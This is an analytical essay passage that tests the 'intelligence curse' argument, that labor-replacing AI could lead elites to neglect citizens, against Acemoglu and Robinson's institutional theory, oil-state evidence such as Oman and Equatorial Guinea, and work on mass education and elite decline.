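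Their example is the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have the best weapons, and they dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to equip large armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth became more equal. In these terms, Drago and Laine fear that AI will resemble bronze and concentrate power in a small elite.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives less support to the idea that rulers invest in people whenever it pays. In their account, rulers may block growth that threatens their power, and a ruler's need for people helps those people only if they can refuse, leave or fight, as the forced labor at Potosí showed. Drago and Laine assume people have such options when they describe employees who can join a competitor and citizens who can remove their leaders, but they don't treat this as a separate part of the argument.

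"Gradual Disempowerment", as first released in January 2025, cites no work by Acemoglu. It credits its discussion of inclusive institutions to Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist best known for arguing that European states developed by raising money and soldiers for war. Tilly is a natural source for Kulveit and his co-authors because rulers who had to raise armies and taxes also had to bargain with the people who supplied them. The paper's argument resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's but is separate from it. Evidence that institutions explain national income doesn't automatically support either AI text.

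### AI companies as extractive institutions

Other writers use Acemoglu and Robinson's terms explicitly, though usually to describe existing problems. In *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, Lahlou (2025) takes the distinction between inclusive and extractive institutions from *Why Nations Fail* and warns that AI could entrench the extractive kind. His example is the gig economy, where platforms use algorithms to manage workers who have little security and few benefits. He expects this to create a class of people who lack the resources to push for change.

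In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) go further and say that generative AI companies themselves often operate as extractive institutions. They argue that as AI makes once-scarce skills abundant, those skills lose value and wages stagnate, while investors keep their gains because their wealth comes from capital. They cite a study that found a 21 percent fall in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, and a 17 percent fall in posts for image creation after image generators arrived. They also object that companies train their models on writers' and artists' work without paying for it, and propose collective licensing with royalties.

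Acemoglu and Robinson apply the term "extractive" to a society's rules, not to companies, and falling demand for a skill isn't extraction in their sense. Creative destruction also reduces demand for some skills, and they regard it as essential to growth. The complaint about training data fits their theory better. If the law lets a few companies take the work of millions of people without payment, it fails to protect most people's property. The relevant institution would then be copyright law. The royalties that Hazra and colleagues want would change that law.

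### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, *The Narrow Corridor*, gives writers on AI a different starting point. The corridor is the range in which state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Acemoglu and Robinson call the state Leviathan, after Hobbes. A despotic Leviathan dominates its society, an absent one is too weak to govern, and a shackled one is strong but answers to an organized public.

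Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push a country out of the corridor on either side. They define AGI as a system that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A government could use AGI to watch and control people far more closely. But if such systems spread quickly to companies and other groups, those groups could become too powerful to govern, and the state could lose its authority.

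They trace these dangers through three levels of government. AI could take over decisions that officials now make with some discretion, agencies could reorganize themselves around AI systems, and how citizens make their views known could change. They recommend technical safeguards, privacy-protecting technology, new forms of public participation, and human oversight in institutions that combine people with AI. They also cite a case that shows why better technology doesn't always make a state more capable. A government's AI system identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up.

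Drago and Laine cite this work's account of the despotic Leviathan to support their view that future autocrats could detect nearly every threat to their rule. The absent Leviathan is harder to reconcile with their proposal to spread AI widely so that no one can monopolize power, because Bullock and colleagues warn that rapid spread could make a society ungovernable. Drago and Laine accept that spreading AI brings risks, so they put much effort into defenses against misuse. Neither theory of institutions can be used to predict whether those defenses will keep up, because that depends on the technology.

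*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score the strength of state and society in different countries over time. The United Kingdom stays in the corridor throughout, while China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. By 2019, Colombia scores about 6.4 for society and 5.7 for the state, compared with roughly 3.2 for both in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The results largely match the classifications in *The Narrow Corridor*, but this is only modest support for them because the models' training data may include the book and discussions of it. Regular scores could still help track whether AI is shifting the balance between state and society.

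### Extraction or exclusion?

Lahlou's gig workers are victims of extraction in the ordinary sense, since the platforms profit from their labor. But in Drago and Laine's scenario, people's work has no market value, so they have little income for anyone to extract, and an elite with labor-replacing AI might leave them out.

Exclusion could be worse than extraction. A landlord who lives off his peasants needs them alive and able to work, and they can hurt him by leaving. An elite that needs nothing from people has no such reason to keep them fed, and a strike or mass departure would not hurt it. But it would also have no economic reason to force them to work, and with enormous wealth it could support them at little cost, if it chose to or was politically obliged to.

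The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes an extreme case in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy, breaks democratic institutions and tears apart the social fabric. He treats this as an unlikely but serious risk, and sees its closest precedent in colonialism's cultural devastation of indigenous societies. The comparison also shows a gap in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which counts North America and Australasia as successes but barely addresses their original inhabitants, whom the settlers' economy mostly did not need.

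Extraction and exclusion aren't sharply distinct. Drago and Laine expect land and energy to keep their value even if human labor loses its own, so an elite could still take something from people who own either. Extraction could come first, as the elite acquired those assets, and exclusion could follow.

### Acemoglu on the direction of technology

Acemoglu's own writing on AI is mostly about a nearer danger, that companies will use it to replace workers rather than make them more productive. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Johnson argue that new technology has enriched ordinary people only when it created new tasks for them as well as automating old ones, and when workers had enough power to claim a share of the gains. They reject the idea that technology follows a fixed path. They think companies could build AI that helps nurses, teachers and electricians solve harder problems, and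 that governments could encourage this by ending tax rules that favor equipment and software over hiring people.

He has also been skeptical about how much AI will do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity across the US economy by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. He reasoned that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, that companies would find it worthwhile to automate about 23 percent of those within the decade, and that automation would cut the cost of each by about 14 percent. Multiplying the three percentages gives the estimate. They came from studies of early language models, and AI can now do far more, so the estimate is a poor guide to the effects of current systems. It also doesn't apply to labor-replacing AI, which by definition would affect nearly every task.

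His argument about direction doesn't depend on that forecast. Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by drawing on the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who argues that people should speed up technologies that protect and empower them. But in Acemoglu's theory, whoever holds power has the most say over which technologies a society adopts. The companies that profit from replacing labor have little reason to redirect AI for the benefit of workers and voters, who would therefore have to do it themselves while employers and governments still need them.

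## Would rulers who did not need citizens' labor become more extractive?

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson model why ruling elites have sometimes given the vote to people they had long excluded. In their model, elites share power because citizens threaten them, not because citizens are useful. They did not have AI in mind, but the model helps separate two changes that writers on AI often treat together: people losing their income from work, and people losing the ability to fight back.

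### When revolt pays

The model has two groups, a rich elite that sets taxes and a larger group of poor citizens who can't vote. The elite receives a share θ of national income, which leaves the citizens 1 − θ. If the citizens revolt, they always win and take everything, but the revolt destroys a share μ of the economy, so they end up with 1 − μ. They therefore gain from revolting when θ > μ, meaning that the elite's share of income is larger than the share a revolt would destroy.

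The invented figures below show how this works in a country with a national income of 100.

| Situation | θ | μ | Citizens' income now | Citizens' income after revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People earn wages | 0.6 | 0.3 | 40 | 70 |
| Labor loses most of its value | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | 70 |
| Labor loses most of its value and machines guard the elite | 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 | 5 |

When labor loses most of its value, citizens' gain from revolt rises from 30 to 60, so poverty alone makes them more dangerous to the elite. The threat disappears only in the last row, where automated security makes revolt so destructive that they would end up worse off.

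Acemoglu and Robinson also let μ stand loosely for the difficulty of organizing a revolt. A citizen who stays at home gains as much from a successful revolution as one who risks death for it, so everyone is tempted to leave the fighting to others. The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that fought French rule in Vietnam, addressed this problem by giving land to peasants who cooperated. Joining a revolt can mean losing wages, which wouldn't deter people without jobs. But AI surveillance that could identify every participant would expose them to punishment, a much stronger deterrent.

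AI could also have the opposite effect on μ. Rebels who captured automated factories might be able to keep them running without the old owners' help, unless the owners could shut them down remotely.

The condition θ > μ leaves out strikes, although Acemoglu and Robinson list them among the threats that influence elites. A strike hurts only an employer or a state that needs the strikers' work. Labor-replacing AI would remove this milder form of pressure and leave people with riskier ones, so the simple model understates what they would lose in addition to their wages.

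### Promises, votes and repression

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains nineteenth-century voting reforms as a response to the threat of revolt. An elite facing a revolt can promise to redistribute income, but citizens have reason to doubt the promise. A war, a harvest failure or a depression may give them a brief chance to organize, but once it has passed, the elite still sets taxes and can cut them to end the redistribution. Citizens who foresee this may prefer to revolt while they can. Giving them the vote makes the promise credible because they can then set taxes themselves.

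In lecture slides for a course on the *Political Economy of Institutions and Development* (2024), Acemoglu shows that when citizens lack the vote, the elite's promises are less credible if citizens can rarely threaten it, because the elite will seldom have to honor those promises. AI that made uprisings rarer would therefore weaken such promises, even if uprisings remained possible. Citizens would have the same reason to doubt a basic income introduced during a wave of layoffs and protests if they later lost the power to defend it.

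The elite's other option is repression, which costs it a share κ of its income. It prefers repression to democracy when it would lose more than κ to the taxes voters would choose. Inequality raises those taxes, so elites in very unequal societies are more willing to repress. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. At lower levels, citizens have too little to gain from revolt, or the elite can satisfy them with smaller concessions. At higher levels, the elite prefers repression. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may help explain why Singapore has seen little pressure for democracy, and why dictators in El Salvador and Paraguay stayed in power for most of the twentieth century. In 2006 they could cite only tentative statistical support for the pattern.

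Labor-replacing AI could push a dictatorship toward repression. It would give the elite more to lose, and it could make repression easier by replacing soldiers and police who might refuse orders.

In a working democracy, citizens already set the taxes. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the majority wants higher taxes when inequality is greater, so AI that enriched a few owners would lead to more redistribution, the opposite of the intelligence curse. But inequality also gives the elite more to gain from a coup, and Acemoglu and Robinson expect it to make democracies less stable. Whether AI led to more redistribution or to the end of democracy would then depend largely on whether the elite could seize power. Automated security forces could make that easier.

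### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states offer a partial test, because their rulers can grow rich without most of their citizens' work. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) compares two countries that each received slightly over $8,000 per person per year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Infant mortality counts only deaths in the first year of life, so the gap would probably be wider if both countries' figures used the same measure.

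Oman's government at first spent little on its citizens. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil revenue began to flow in the 1960s, told British diplomats that they had lost India because they "educated the people." His 1968 budget gave 75 percent to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. Meanwhile, a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar had become openly Marxist and aimed to take over the whole country. When a second group began attacks in northern Oman in 1970, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. The country had 3 schools that year and 68 by 1973.

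Qaboos and his British advisers believed that development would prevent a revolution. The rebels threatened the regime with guns, not by withholding labor, and this was enough to change how the regime spent its money. The previous sultan had the same oil and much the same population but had spent very little on the population. Oman therefore fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model better than a theory in which rulers look after people because they need their labor.

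Eibl and Hertog then tested the idea across the world. They compared countries where a mass movement threatened to take over the central government with weighted combinations of similar countries that faced no such threat. In oil-rich states, secondary school enrollment was on average 15 percentage points higher in the 15 years after the threat appeared, and access to health care and education became more equal. They found no consistent improvement in oil-poor states or where the rebels wanted to secede. Oil let rulers pay for both soldiers and schools, and physical repression increased along with welfare.

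The enrollment result rests on only nine oil-rich countries. The findings hold for leftist movements but not for the few religious and right-wing ones, perhaps because leftists made clearer demands for redistribution. The findings cover some rulers who faced one kind of pressure, mostly in the twentieth century.

Drago and Laine quote the comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea and treat generosity as the exception. Eibl and Hertog agree that oil-rich rulers who face no serious threat will tend to enrich themselves and neglect the public, but their evidence suggests that welfare can outlast the threat that prompted it. By Acemoglu and Robinson's logic, Qaboos of Oman could have taken back his concessions once he had defeated the rebels in 1976, yet child mortality kept falling for decades. Eibl and Hertog argue that welfare programs often last because cutting them would give opponents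 something to rally around. This protects the programs only if the ruler has reason to fear those opponents, and a ruler with a reliable automated army might not.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

The broader claim that oil harms democracy is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that earlier studies mostly compared different countries over short periods, which can miss other reasons why a country has both oil and a dictator. They instead followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no evidence that resource wealth made countries less democratic.

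Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and argued that this might be true before the 1970s but not afterward. In that decade many governments nationalized their oil industries and oil prices rose sharply, so governments received much more of the oil income. If this explains the change, it matters who collects the income from AI. A state that taxed AI companies heavily, or took them over, would resemble an oil state more than one that left the profits to private owners. Private owners could still use their wealth to influence the state, but the oil studies provide little evidence about that.

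In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), a review of the field, Ross concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. This is narrower than claiming that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. It would better support a prediction that AI wealth will help existing autocrats stay in power than a prediction that it will bring down elected governments.

Political and material losses do not always go together. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950 and had not been rich in resources before. Their incomes rose and stayed higher, people became better educated and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions weakened. For AI, this suggests that citizens could become richer while losing political power. Such a society might look successful, but its citizens' prosperity would depend on rulers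 continuing to spend money on them.

An insecure ruler may spend oil money to win over the public, as Qaboos did by building schools in Oman, or to buy the support of a small group. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* finds that in dictatorships, oil is most likely to do harm when leaders expect a short time in office. Such leaders tend to buy the support of a few instead of paying for services that benefit everyone. Rulers whom AI made secure would have less need to do this, but also less need to win over the public. The oil evidence can't show which effect would be stronger, because no oil-rich ruler has been as secure as an automated army might make one.

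### Norway's head start

Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana among the countries that have done well despite great resource wealth. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and its voters could decide how to use the money. This suggests that good institutions can protect a country if they exist before the windfall.

Statistical evidence also supports this. *Institutional Comparative Statics* (Robinson and Torvik, 2011) reports a study by Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Torvik that ranked countries on the rule of law, corruption, the quality of the bureaucracy and the safety of property and contracts. Mineral wealth was associated with faster growth in the top 38 percent of countries, which included Botswana, Chile and Malaysia, and with slower growth in the bottom 62 percent, which included Cameroon, Mexico and Venezuela.

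Glaeser and colleagues' objection to similar scores applies here too. A government may earn a good score because it handles its mineral wealth well. The study also measures growth, which is a poor guide to whether citizens have any power.

Robinson and Torvik argue that the same economic change can help people in one country and hurt them in another, depending on the institutions already there. In South Africa, the real wages of black gold miners were 20 percent lower in 1970 than in 1911. Their wages should have risen, because the mines needed a great deal of labor and the price of gold rose in the first half of the twentieth century. But white South Africans, about a fifth of the population, controlled the state and used it to supply the mines with cheap labor, and a higher gold price gave them more reason to do so.

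The mines paid these workers less even though they needed them more, much as some eastern European landlords had done with their serfs after the Black Death. If institutions can keep people from benefiting when their work is needed, they might also protect people whose work is not needed. Norway offers some support for this, since its state earns a great deal from oil and still looks after its citizens. But most of its revenue comes from other sources, and it still needs workers, officials and soldiers. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, which is much easier than governing a country where almost nobody's work has value.

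### Schools that taught obedience

Drago and Laine assume that states educate people largely because skilled workers bring in more tax revenue. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues instead, in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), that states turned to mass education when violence from below frightened their elites, who had come to doubt that repression and concessions were enough to keep order. Primary schools were meant to teach children to obey. Paglayan told UC San Diego Today that politicians believed sitting still, following schedules and marching in silence would shape how children behaved as adults.

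Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025) reports that her later book supports this with enrollment figures for 42 countries in Europe and the Americas from 1828 onward. Some of the evidence about motives is quite direct. Econlib's *Obedience School* recounts her example of a Prussian king who worried that peasants with too much education would leave for the cities. His advisers proposed separate compulsory lessons for rural schools, designed not to help children get city jobs. A state that wanted the most productive workers would have had no reason to do this.

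The historian Jonathan Zimmerman, reviewing the book in Education Next (2025), objects that most of the data come from Europe and Latin America and that the passages on the United States seem chosen to fit its argument. For instance, the book quotes Thomas Jefferson on schools as guarantors of "peace and order" but leaves out his hope that education would make citizens more watchful. Reformers such as Frederick Douglass and Jane Addams also campaigned for public schools. Governments could have had several motives, and people could use their schooling in ways the schools' founders did not intend.

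Paglayan's account weakens one step in the intelligence curse argument. If fear of unrest was a major reason for building schools, governments wouldn't necessarily close them when education stopped raising tax revenue. They might keep the schools open and teach loyalty instead of useful skills. AI might also be able to monitor or persuade people more cheaply than teachers could. School spending on its own would then be a poor sign of whether a state still served its people.

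### Is AI enough like oil?

An oil field can earn money for decades after the first well, and competitors can't copy it. An AI company has to keep paying for research, chips and electricity, because a rival with a better or cheaper model can take its customers. If competition stays strong, customers will get most of the benefit through lower prices, and AI companies may earn too little in lasting rents for a government to live off.

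Drago and Laine still expect the leading AI companies to become "the new rentiers." They think a few companies will control AI because it takes so much capital to develop. These companies could charge every business and government that used AI in place of workers, then move into other industries themselves. But they would have to keep out new competitors, and it's far from certain that they could.

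But the intelligence curse could occur even if AI companies earned no rents. If many companies sold AI cheaply, human labor would still lose its value. The owners of land, energy and other scarce inputs could collect the rents instead, and the state could tax those rents.

Two other differences make AI look more dangerous than oil. Oil runs out, so a ruler who plans ahead has some reason to develop other industries and the people who would work in them. Drago and Laine point out that AI won't run out. The second difference is that oil replaces citizens only as a source of revenue, while AI and robotics could also replace the soldiers and officials whom every oil state still needs.

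Another, more hopeful difference is that AI could produce far more wealth than oil. Eibl and Hertog found that rulers with oil money could afford welfare when they wanted to buy support. Rulers with AI could afford much more, but they would still need a motive to provide it.

### Elites can lose their place

The intelligence curse argument mostly assumes that those who own the economy when AI replaces labor will keep their wealth and power. Beren Millidge doubts this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. He considers a future in which humans contribute almost nothing but live well as a rentier class because they own the capital that AI uses. He doesn't expect this to happen by default in a competitive economy, even if humans own everything at the start and the law continues to protect their property. He compares these human owners to the feudal aristocracy at the start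 of the Industrial Revolution.

English landowners, for example, started with most of the country's wealth and a firm hold on Parliament, yet industrialists overtook them without anyone confiscating their estates. They declined slowly, and many stayed rich for generations. A similar decline could leave today's owners comfortable for a long time, though faster growth would probably shorten that time.

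A reader commenting on Millidge's essay notes that the aristocrats could in theory have tried to stop industrialization to preserve their power. Acemoglu and Robinson's work on creative destruction suggests that some elites would try. A government that feared AI companies might restrict them or take them over. Restrictions could protect workers for a while, but the country would risk falling behind foreign rivals. A takeover could give the same few people control of both the state and the AI.

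The fall of an elite wouldn't necessarily help anyone else. The industrialists who displaced the English landowners needed large numbers of workers, who eventually used strikes and votes to win a share of the gains. Whoever displaced the owners of a fully automated economy, whether other people or AI systems, would not need workers.
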